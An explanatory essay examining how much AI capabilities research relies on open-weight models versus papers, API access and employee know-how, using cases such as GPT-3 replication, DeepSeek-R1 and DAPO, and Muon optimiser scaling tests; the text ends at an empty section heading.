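# How Much AI Capabilities Research Depends on Closed Models, Papers and Employee Know-How Rather Than Open Weights

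## What capabilities research uses, and what the question is

Capabilities research aims to make AI models more able, or cheaper to train and run. Safety research aims to make models behave as intended and to check that they do. Both use models that other people have trained. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are well-known open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access instead. Outsiders can send requests to these closed models and read the answers, but can't download them.

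Many people expect open weights to speed up capabilities research and restrictions on them to slow it down. Supporters of open release welcome the faster progress, while some people who worry about advanced AI see it as a drawback. In July 2026 Microsoft, Meta and other companies signed an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), arguing that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without training one from scratch, and that the resulting competition spurs innovation. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend and Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The letter offers no measurements, and most of the benefits it lists concern the spread of AI through the economy rather than progress in building better models. Whether restricting open weights would slow that progress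 depends on what researchers use in their work.

### How developers build a language model

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are called weights, and training adjusts them in small steps to reduce the model's mistakes. The architecture specifies how the layers connect and what each one computes. Most current models use a version of the transformer, an architecture whose attention mechanism helps the model draw on the parts of a text most relevant to the task.

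The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect text and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful content, and balance topics and sources. In pretraining, the model trains on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model reasons, uses tools and responds. The model learns to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning. It can also learn from its own attempts through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. Developers alternate between post-training and evaluation, which tests what the model can do, until they are satisfied with the results.

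Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Since early 2025, however, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from using more compute when the model runs, and less from size alone. This shift supports the view that open weights matter, because post-training starts from a finished base model, which an open release provides for free.

AI labs spend most of their compute budgets on experiments rather than final training runs, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. These experiments test, for instance, whether a new method still works at larger scale. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with far less compute than the American leaders, also spend much more on experiments than on final runs. Information that helps a lab decide which experiments to run or skip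 is therefore very valuable.

### The inputs besides compute

Researchers can alter a model with open weights and examine its internals. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight open model families, and found 258 that needed the weights. They also reviewed 137 papers that used closed models. In these, researchers only prompted the model, sending it inputs and studying the outputs, except in eight papers that the team had sought out because they fine-tuned a closed model. The table compares these uses with what is possible through a closed model's API, the interface that software uses to send the model requests.

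| What the researcher does | Share of the 258 open-weight papers | Possible through a closed model's API? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning: adapting a model to a task or field | 67% | In part |
| Examination: studying the model's internal workings | 27% | In part |
| Compression: making the model smaller or less precise | 27% | No |
| Modification: other changes, such as longer inputs | 16% | No |
| Continued pretraining: adding general knowledge | 8% | No |
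| Combination: merging models or parts of them | 8% | No |
| Hardware benchmarking: testing models on different chips | 1% | No |
| Prompting | Not counted | Yes |

Fine-tuning a closed model through its developer's service is much more limited than fine-tuning open weights. As of June 2025, OpenAI's service accepted 512 megabytes of data by default, offered three training methods with a handful of settings, and reported only summary measures of error and accuracy. Researchers could not see what changed inside the model. OpenAI had also cut the data limit from one gigabyte while Miller and colleagues were doing their research, which shows how little control outside researchers have over such a service. *Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of 1,026 findings about AI models drawn from papers at one leading conference, shows a similar divide. Most findings about both open and closed models rest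 on correlations, but those that rest on interventions inside a model come mostly from open models.

Developers who publish a model's weights usually keep the training data and training code private. Anyone who downloads the model can see its architecture and final weights, but has to guess how it was trained.

Researchers can get answers from a closed model, and these are usually better than an open model's. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's combined capability index. Researchers can use a closed model's answers as training data, as grades for another model's work, or as finished work such as code. Distillation, which means training a student model on a stronger teacher model's outputs, usually requires only the teacher's answers. Researchers need the teacher's weights only when they want the student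 to match the teacher's internal signals as well as its text.

A paper describes a method. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, which scores each of a model's attempts at a problem against its other attempts at the same problem. Any competent team can write its own version without using DeepSeek's weights. But papers tend to leave out failed variants and the settings that took months to find, and a method that works in a small published test may fail in a large run.

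Experienced employees have learned to judge which published techniques still work at scale, whether a training run is unhealthy, and which experiments would waste a month. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that they gained it through practice and never fully wrote it down. It spreads when researchers change jobs or talk to friends at other labs.

Epoch AI names three ways a lab with a tenth of the frontier's compute might keep up: inventing better methods, replicating those of the frontier labs (through public information, gossip and job moves), and training on the outputs of frontier models, known as distillation. None of them requires a rival's weights. This is some evidence that capabilities research doesn't depend on open weights, but it is weaker than it seems, because the leaders' models are closed and nobody could have downloaded them anyway. Part of Epoch AI's own evidence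 on distillation comes from an experiment with two open models, in which Qwen models of several sizes were trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

### The claim that open weights matter little

The argument for this claim is that capabilities research studies how to train better models, while weights are only the result of training. When Meta released Llama and xAI released Grok, neither company seems to have given away an architecture or training method that rivals found interesting. On this view, the releases did nothing to bring more advanced AI closer. Frontier labs already had better models, and anyone who wanted to know how those models were built would have learned more from a paper or a new colleague than from weights.

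The essayist Scott Alexander takes a similar position in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026). He recalls that he objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because he assumed in 2016 that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so anyone with a model could become a frontier lab. He writes that people who have an open model today "can use it but not improve upon it".

That claim is wrong if taken literally. In one case that Miller and colleagues describe, researchers at Ohio State University fine-tuned several open models on chemistry data, and one of the resulting models beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that open weights rarely help anyone build a model that is *generally* stronger than the best closed ones, and that the insights that do help reach researchers by other paths. Even the architecture, which releasing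 the weights necessarily reveals, often appears in a paper too.

There are several arguments that open weights could advance capabilities research even if they reveal no secrets. One is that they make experiments cheap for many people. If much of the remaining progress lies in scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan and act, thousands of tinkerers may find what a few labs would miss. Those who think capabilities research depends little on open weights answer that nearly all useful scaffolding work could have been done through APIs.

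Another reply comes from the history of open-source software, where people have often rushed to build on a free standard component. The usual example is image generation, where hobbyists and academics built many tools on one openly released model. The parallel for language models is weaker so far. People point to agent software and to merging, in which researchers average the weights of several models to get a better one. Sceptics think merging has contributed close to nothing to overall progress, but neither side has measured its contribution.

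According to the more indirect investment argument, open models lead to more research and more profitable products, which attract money that pays for larger training runs. Each step is plausible, but investors also fund closed models. The argument therefore depends on how much *extra* investment open release brings in, which its proponents do not estimate.

The last reply is that safety research may gain more from open weights than capabilities research does, because much of it tries to verify the properties of a finished model, and a release provides one. If so, open weights could be good on balance even if they speed up capabilities somewhat. That is a reason to favour release, but it doesn't change how much open weights speed up capabilities.

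### Use, dependence and whose research

People arguing about open weights often confuse how much researchers use them with how much they need them. Use is easier to measure. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) identified the models used in 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing. Of the papers published since 2023, 53.6% used at least one open-weight model and 47.8% used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic; a paper could count in both groups. The open models were mostly small, with a median of 8 billion parameters.

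*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) covered 157,446 papers from across the sciences. In the first half of 2026, open-weight families appeared in 44.0% of papers that used a single model family and in 87.2% of those that used several. Dunivin warns against reading the second figure as near-total reliance, because papers that compare models include many for breadth, and an open model among them need not be the main instrument. Neither study isolates capabilities research, so a paper that uses Qwen to sort medical notes counts the same as one that tests a new training method.

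Researchers depend on a resource to the extent that they would lose something by replacing it. Counts of use are a poor guide to this, partly because researchers often choose between closed and open models without examining the choice, as *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes. Someone who prompts an open model out of habit could switch to a closed one tomorrow, but might later lose access to it. Dong and colleagues found that 34.3% of the papers using closed models relied on at least one version that its provider has since shut down. Someone who compresses models has no closed substitute, and would have to train a model or use an older open one.

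*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take back weights it has already released. A restriction would therefore cut researchers off from future releases but leave them the models they have today. The loss would start small and grow as those models aged.

The answer also depends on who is doing the research. Staff at a frontier lab can modify and inspect the weights of their own models, so a weaker model from outside adds little. Follower labs train their own models some months behind the frontier, with much less compute; Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. These labs can also experiment on their own models, and many publish the weights. Universities can rarely afford to pretrain a large model, so they would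 lose the most without open weights.

University researchers' work is also the easiest to see. In the sample Miller and colleagues studied, 87% of the papers that needed open weights had at least one university author and 50% had a company author; many had both. The team cautions that universities publish more than other organisations and that the sample can't be used to draw conclusions about unpublished research. Any estimate based on papers will therefore overrepresent the people who need open weights most. How much a setback to university research would slow frontier progress depends on how much the frontier labs use that research. Epoch AI credits OpenAI and Google with modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, but adds that big labs still follow the academic literature.

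None of this settles whether developers should release weights, because the main objections do not depend on whether release speeds up capabilities research. Tse and colleagues explain that users can remove an open model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and that its developer can neither monitor them nor recall the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise says that open weights are valuable for safety research but risk misuse that nobody can monitor. Opinions differ more on loss of control, where an AI system acts against human wishes and people cannot stop it. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Alexander thinks that nobody can permanently align a model that anyone may download and retrain, but he estimates that open models lag closed ones by about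 six months and expects this to leave some time to prepare.

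## Taking ideas from papers and from rivals' announcements

Rivals can't download a frontier lab's best models, so they have to learn its methods in other ways. Sometimes the lab publishes a full paper with the architecture, training settings and results. More often it publishes a technical report that describes the model but leaves out much of how it was trained. Rivals can also learn from trying a product that something is possible. Rumours spread too, sometimes well before an announcement. Ben Cottier notes in *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022) that a published article appears to have mentioned OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, or an early version of it, 11 months before OpenAI announced it.

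### From reading about GPT-3 to building a copy

OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-3 in May 2020 but kept the weights private. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Cottier, 2022) traces how other developers came to build similar models, drawing on public sources and exchanges with about 30 experts. Many of its figures are Cottier's estimates, with wide ranges.

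A rival first needs a reason to try. Google and DeepMind, then separate labs, already had the engineers, data and compute to build something like GPT-3, but according to Cottier they hadn't realized how useful such a model would be or how predictably performance would improve with size. His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up their work by six months, with a range of one to 18 months. He couldn't tell how much of the speedup came from the paper, from inside knowledge or from public excitement, which surged only after people began posting what they had done with GPT-3 through its API. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher at DeepMind, told him that the lab had already begun building larger models, "but GPT-3 did add an organizational push".

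Next, the rival needs the method. The developers in Cottier's case studies all published their architecture, training process and hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each training step. He estimates that a full list of these settings saves about 8% of the compute needed to copy a model like GPT-3. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, based the settings of its GPT-NeoX-20B model on GPT-3's, which saved it perhaps a month.

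Someone who reads a description of a method still has to write the code. OpenAI did not release the software it used to train GPT-3, and Nvidia's researchers spent time filling the gap with a toolkit called Megatron-LM. Cottier thinks the shortage of open code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta, which had more engineers, by about two weeks. A shortage of large datasets, and of code for preparing them, delayed EleutherAI by roughly another four weeks.

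Finally, the rival has to train the model, and reading does little to shorten that step. Compute was the biggest obstacle in these cases, followed by finding people with experience of training at this scale.

Within seven months of GPT-3, DeepMind had a better model called Gopher, which it published a year later. The first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, released in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. It was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests. Its final training run cost an estimated $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3, partly because chips had improved.

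Open weights had little to do with this spread. Developers built nine models of GPT-3's class before OPT-175B, and none of those developers made the weights widely available. The method had therefore already spread among the companies able to use it by the time outsiders could get such weights. *OPT* (2022) explains that Meta's researchers wanted to share their models with other researchers because the developers of similar models offered at most an API, which made those models hard to study. Open code did help, since Meta, EleutherAI and the startup AI21 Labs all used Megatron-LM.

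### Copying from an announcement

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a purer case, because outsiders began without a paper. DeepMind showed its results in late 2020 and published the method on 15 July 2021, the same day that a small academic team published its own system, RoseTTAFold. According to Epoch AI, the academics knew that AlphaFold 2 compared related protein sequences, used attention, and predicted the structure in a single trained system, but they did not know the exact architecture, the loss functions (the measures of error that training reduces) or DeepMind's improvements to training.

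The RoseTTAFold team had no AlphaFold weights to work from, but came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy within about seven months. On a score for how well predicted protein shapes match real ones, RoseTTAFold reached 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 reached 90.2%. Details that DeepMind had not yet disclosed presumably account for some of the gap, but RoseTTAFold also used only about half as much compute, so the gap doesn't measure the value of those details.

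Language-model developers did something similar with reasoning models, which are trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI announced the first, o1, in September 2024 and kept its weights and training method private. Several labs followed within months, including DeepSeek, which released R1 in January 2025. Training R1 took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. Epoch AI's guess for o1 is ten times higher, though it calls that figure speculative.

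Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of the o1 announcement. Even if this is true, OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the real lag was longer. The labs that followed OpenAI did not have o1's weights. Epoch AI compares such cases to the four-minute mile, because labs put far more effort into something once another lab has shown that it is possible.

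In these cases, methods spread even though there were no weights to download, so we can't tell how much weights would have added. DeepSeek-R1 is more informative because DeepSeek published both a technical report and the weights.

### What DeepSeek's report left out

DeepSeek disclosed that it trained R1 with its reinforcement learning method GRPO and with rewards from simple automatic rules. It did not release its training data or its configurations for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model.

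*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, measured the effect of the missing details. The researchers started with Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model on which DeepSeek had also tried its method. The model wrote 16 answers to each maths problem. GRPO takes each answer's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely.

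With plain GRPO, the model scored 30% on AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition. DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same starting point. The team looked for the problems and added fixes one after another. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

| Change, added to those above it | Problem it addresses | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | | 30% |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | Training punishes sound reasoning for being long | 36% |
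| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | The model's attempts become nearly identical | 38% |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | A sudden penalty makes the reward noisy | 41% |
| Give every token the same weight | Each token in a long answer counts for too little | 42% |
| Skip problems the model always or never solves | Such problems teach the model nothing | 50% |

The last fix follows from the arithmetic. If all 16 answers are right, each reward equals the average, so every result is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens more often as the model improves. The second fix raises the cap on how much one training step can increase a token's probability from the usual 20% to 28%. Under the usual cap, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% is unaffected.

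The gain from each fix depends on the order in which the team added them, so the table doesn't show how much each would help alone. It also doesn't show whether DeepSeek used the same fixes. But it gives a rough idea of how much a competent team can lose by following a partial report. These researchers lost 17 points, which they recovered only by working out the details themselves. They ended up beating DeepSeek's result with half as many training steps. They then published the algorithm, the code and 17,000 training problems, so the next team didn't have to repeat the work.

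### Did the weights or the report spread the idea?

DeepSeek's report on R1 showed that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers could produce strong reasoning, and explained roughly how to do it. The weights, released the same day, provided only the finished model. Crediting the weights for the wave of reasoning models that followed is a mistake, and a common one when a developer publishes a model and a report together. DeepSeek had already described GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train R1, in a 2024 paper.

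The *DAPO* team trained its model without R1's weights. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes another project that did not use them, SimpleRL-Reason at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, which applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-Math-7B using only 8,000 maths problems.

Other teams did use R1 itself, mainly by fine-tuning smaller models to imitate its worked solutions. Two of these projects, AM and Light-R1, scored 72.7% and 73.0% on AIME 2024 with 32-billion-parameter models, about the same as the 72.6% scored by the model DeepSeek had made in the same way. A team can collect such solutions through an API, although running R1 on its own machines avoids the provider's limits. The Light-R1 team also used a smaller open model from DeepSeek to help pick out hard problems.

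Open weights also contributed, because almost all of these teams started from Qwen2.5. University groups in particular need somebody's base model to try out a method like GRPO. ByteDance could have used one of its own models, but its results would then have been much harder to compare with DeepSeek's 47%. Open base models therefore helped researchers test and improve the idea, although the idea came from a report.

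Lambert (2026) writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that researchers in both the United States and China did their experiments on Llama when it was the best open model. He thinks their findings influenced later models even where companies never said so. Researchers now use Qwen in the same way. Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, expects open models to have the most influence in two areas, one of which is fundamental research. He describes both areas as slower-moving than the frontier, but says language-model research is moving so quickly that its results may reach the frontier much sooner than usual. He gives no measurements, so it is plausible but not established that open weights help the leading labs in this way.

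Developers can also publish a paper without the weights, or the weights without a paper. OpenAI published a detailed paper on GPT-3 but not the weights, and nine comparable models followed before anyone could easily download one. Meta released the weights of Llama 4 in 2025 without a technical report, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes. It found that open developers disclose more than closed ones on average, but that three of the most influential, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, are "quite opaque". To judge the effect of releasing a model's weights, it helps to ask what rivals would have lacked if the developer had published only the report and offered the model through an API. In R1's case, follower labs with their own base models would have lacked very little. Academic groups would have lost some convenience and control, but they depended much more on Qwen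 than on R1.

### Why copying doesn't close the gap

Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas is enough for a lab to overcome a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Even if a lab understood a rival's new method on the day the rival released its model, it would still have to train a new model of its own. That might take three months, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime. In practice the lab would also need time to find out which parts of the method matter, as the *DAPO* team did. The heavy spending on experiments at MiniMax and Zhipu AI suggests that copying hasn't removed the need for this work.

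The leaders can also copy DeepSeek, since they can read its papers as easily as it can read theirs, and they can inspect its models as well. If a trick helps both sides equally, a tenfold gap between them stays tenfold. Epoch AI also cites an economic finding that when firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a company's market value rises by 2–3%. This suggests that knowledge spreads between firms, though not nearly enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Epoch AI concedes that market value and compute are not directly comparable.

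Training time delays the copying of some methods more than others. A lab usually has to pretrain a model again to copy a new architecture, but it can apply a new post-training method to a base model it already has, which may be why reasoning models spread so fast. Epoch AI's figure of three months is an illustration rather than a measurement, and it may be too long for post-training.

Epoch AI is also asking who ends up ahead, which is a different question from how fast the field moves. Labs that copy each other can all speed up while the gap between them stays the same. For example, a leading lab could advance the frontier by adopting an idea from DeepSeek and getting more out of it with more compute. Publication by follower labs could therefore speed up capabilities research considerably without helping those labs catch up. But most of that effect would come from their papers, so it would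 continue under a restriction on weights for as long as the labs kept publishing.

### What companies still publish

In 2022 Cottier thought it 70% likely that the three leading developers, Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would become more closed about their language models. Later evidence supports his forecast. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind, by then merged with Google's other main AI lab, held back certain papers for six months and required several approvals before publication, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the aim was to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Six months is almost as long as the academics needed to come close to AlphaFold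 2. An embargo that long keeps the details from rivals when they most want them, but if the company launches a product in the meantime, rivals still learn that the method works.

Disclosure about the models themselves has fallen too. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* counted 102 notable models from 2025. Their developers withheld the training code for 81 and released it as open source for four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the length of training for several of their largest models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores companies on openness about matters such as data and compute. The 13 companies it scored in 2025 averaged 40 points out of 100, down from an average of 58 a year earlier, though some of that drop reflects new criteria and a different set of companies.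 Google, OpenAI, xAI, Amazon, Mistral and Midjourney earned no points for disclosing basic facts about their models, such as size and architecture.

Few AI startups publish many scientific papers. A team led by John Ioannidis at Stanford looked for papers whose first or corresponding author worked at one of 317 private AI companies valued at over $1 billion. More than half of the companies had none, according to *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026). OpenAI accounted for nearly 40% of all citations in the sample, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more such papers. The study understates how much AI companies disclose, because it leaves out the blog posts and technical reports in which they now announce most of their work. It also reveals little about Google or Meta, which are publicly traded and too old to count as startups.

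The companies have a commercial reason to withhold research. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, points out in the same article that a drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, while an AI company often gains little by disclosing a technical advance. The standard cautionary example is Google's 2017 paper on the transformer. Google patented parts of the design, but its competitors built an industry on it without paying. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish because they feared the findings could expose trade secrets.

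OpenAI moved slightly the other way in November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some of the company's internal pretraining results for the first time, according to 第一财经's *模型太强而不敢发布* (2026). The results measure how well each model predicts the next token, and lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and Pachocki wrote that models below 0.8 had begun to make breakthroughs in mathematics and cybersecurity. The figures show progress without revealing the methods behind it. Results like these could still encourage rivals, since much of GPT-3's influence on Google and DeepMind came from the news that larger models kept getting better.

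Follower labs publish more about their methods. DeepSeek has described GRPO and MLA, a form of attention that needs less memory, and ByteDance helped publish the complete *DAPO* system. Lambert wrote in February 2026 that many Chinese labs build on one another's work and deliberately share ideas, while in Silicon Valley technical secrets spread more through conversations between friends at different companies. But DeepSeek and Alibaba both scored in the bottom half of the transparency index.

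As the frontier labs publish less, these reports make up a growing share of the public information about training a strong model. Many accompany a release of weights, and a developer that had to stop releasing its models might also stop writing the reports.

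## Testing architectures and training methods

A lab that reads about a rival's method still has to test whether it works in its own models. Researchers test new architectures and new training methods in much the same way. They train small models from scratch with and without the change, measure how the gain varies with model size, and repeat the comparison on larger models before adopting or dropping the change.

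### One test from start to finish

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, went through these steps with Muon, an optimiser, which is the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments to its weights. Most developers used AdamW, which scales each weight's adjustment separately, whereas Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at once. The proposed adjustment to a matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V give the directions of the change and Σ gives its strength in each direction. Muon replaces this with approximately UVᵀ, which is equally strong in every direction, so that a few directions don't dominate the training.

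Muon had already beaten AdamW on small models. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su et al., 2025) describes how Moonshot tested it on larger ones. The researchers searched for AdamW's best settings, because almost any new method looks good next to a badly tuned old one. When they trained larger models on more text, Muon's advantage shrank and some weights kept growing. They stopped the growth with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and they rescaled the update to each weight matrix to suit its shape.

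The team then compared the optimisers on models of five sizes, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and fitted a curve to each optimiser's results. According to these curves, Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss. Moonshot then trained a 16-billion-parameter model, Moonlight, with Muon on 5.7 trillion tokens, and later used a variant of Muon for its flagship model, Kimi K2.

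Moonshot trained Moonlight and the models in the five-size comparison from scratch, so it didn't need the weights of Llama or DeepSeek-V3. It used Llama's architecture for the comparison models and DeepSeek-V3's for Moonlight, partly so it could compare Moonlight with DeepSeek's published results.

### Gains that change with size

Many teams tune the old method less carefully than the new one. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten newer optimisers. It found that changing only the learning rate could double the training speed of a 100-million-parameter model that used GPT-3's published settings. Many reported twofold speedups came from comparisons with a weak baseline like this. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the fastest optimisers, including Muon, were up to 1.4 times as fast at 100 million parameters but only about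 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. The ranking of two optimisers could also reverse late in training, so researchers can't safely save compute by stopping a test early.

Other teams got different results. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needed 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW in tests on models of up to 4 billion parameters. *Muon* (2025) put the saving at about half the compute, and found that it grew slightly with model size. In *When Does Muon Actually Win* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every comparison where both optimisers used the same data, but AdamW led on language models when the researchers compared training time. The standard version of Muon took up more than half of that time. The gain therefore depends on how well researchers tune AdamW, how long they train, and whether they measure data or training time, so a lab can't look up the gain for its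 own models.

A change can save compute in small tests but lose its value in larger runs, as an invented example shows. Let C be the compute used in a training run, as a multiple of the smallest test. Suppose the old method reaches a loss of 3.00 × C^−0.050 and the new one reaches 2.94 × C^−0.048. The new method starts with a lower loss but improves slightly more slowly as compute grows. Setting the losses equal, the new method needs about 0.656 × C^1.042 compute to match the old method's loss at C.

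| Compute, old method (illustrative) | Loss reached | Compute, new method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.66 | 34% |
| 10 | 2.67 | 7.2 | 28% |
| 100 | 2.38 | 80 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 875 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 1.89 | 9,640 | 4% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 106,000 | −6% |

A team that ran only the smallest test would expect to save a third of its compute on the largest run, but would need 6% more. Tests at 1, 10 and 100 would show the savings shrinking, but wouldn't predict the largest run's result exactly. If the new method's exponent were 0.049 instead of 0.048, it would still save 16% on that run. Small tests can easily miss such a slight difference, which is why labs run bigger ones.

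Moonshot's fitted curves, 2.506 × C^−0.052 for Muon and 2.608 × C^−0.054 for AdamW, have the same shape. Taken literally, they imply that Muon's saving slowly shrinks with scale, but the published exponents are too rounded to show how quickly.

Some gains grow with scale instead. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. The estimated gain at the scale of 2017's models is about 77 times. Most of the later improvements tested gave less than a twofold gain each, and the gain barely changed with scale. The improvements also overlapped, so combining them gave a total gain of only 7.9 times, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying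 their separate gains. A lab therefore has to test its changes together as well as one by one.

These models had at most 29 million parameters, and the estimates for larger ones are extrapolated far beyond that size. If the pattern holds, labs with the most compute gain the most from some of the best ideas, and a small lab might reject such an idea because it helps little in a small test.

A method can also fail outright at scale. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a running signal that passes through the whole network. Hyper-connections widen this signal into several streams and let the model learn how to mix them. DeepSeek's researchers found that training often became unstable when they stacked many such layers (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). They solved the problem by requiring the entries of each mixing matrix to be non-negative and every row and column to add up to one.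 Neither one such matrix nor a product of many can amplify the overall signal, so it stays stable even in a deep network.

### Why finished weights rarely help

Training fits a model's weights to one particular architecture. If researchers change how the layers connect, the model usually performs badly until they train it further. Even then, comparing the two designs would be unfair, because the old one has had trillions of tokens of training. Researchers therefore train both versions from scratch with the same data or compute.

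Testing a training method on downloaded weights can also give misleading results. *MuonAll* (2025) reports that Moonshot's researchers tried Muon for supervised fine-tuning of a public model and found it only about as good as AdamW. Anyone who had tested Muon only this way would have missed its benefits in pretraining.

Researchers can sometimes convert a finished model instead of training a new one from scratch. Google's researchers altered finished models and trained them a little further to use grouped-query attention, which saves memory by letting several parts of the attention mechanism share stored information. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) presents a way to fit DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA), which also saves memory, into existing transformers. Developers can also extend the length of text a model handles by changing how it represents each token's position and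 continuing its training. These methods cost far less than pretraining a new model, but an outside team can use them only if somebody has published the weights.

Post-training methods such as GRPO are a bigger exception, because researchers can only test them on a finished base model, which at a university is usually an open-weight one.

Universities can test architectures and optimisers without anyone else's weights, though only at small scale. Wen and colleagues at Stanford trained their models on the equivalent of about 12 Nvidia H100 chips. They used Llama 2's architecture, Llama 3's tokeniser and public datasets. Developers could keep publishing all of these if releasing weights were restricted.

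### How much labs spend on experiments

Testing at several scales is expensive. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of three companies' research and development compute went into the final training runs of their released models. Two of the companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, had disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

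| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Zhipu AI | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Testing architectures took only part of the remaining money, which also paid for synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. The estimates are also rough. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. For OpenAI, Epoch AI relied on press reports about investor documents, which included projections for the last quarter of 2024, and had to guess how the company spread its research costs over several years. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so their share of the computation is probably smaller than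 their share of the spending.

Even so, the figures suggest that finding out what works costs much more than training the released model. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works from the leaders could therefore match their results for a fraction of the cost. Such a competitor should be able to skip many experiments and spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Zhipu AI does not, and three companies are too few to confirm or reject it.

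Weights reflect the choices a lab made after its experiments, but they don't show which alternatives it rejected or how the gains changed with model size. A rival that wants to scale a design further than its inventor did still has to run tests. The leading labs can afford many more of them. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

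### The compute behind 36 innovations

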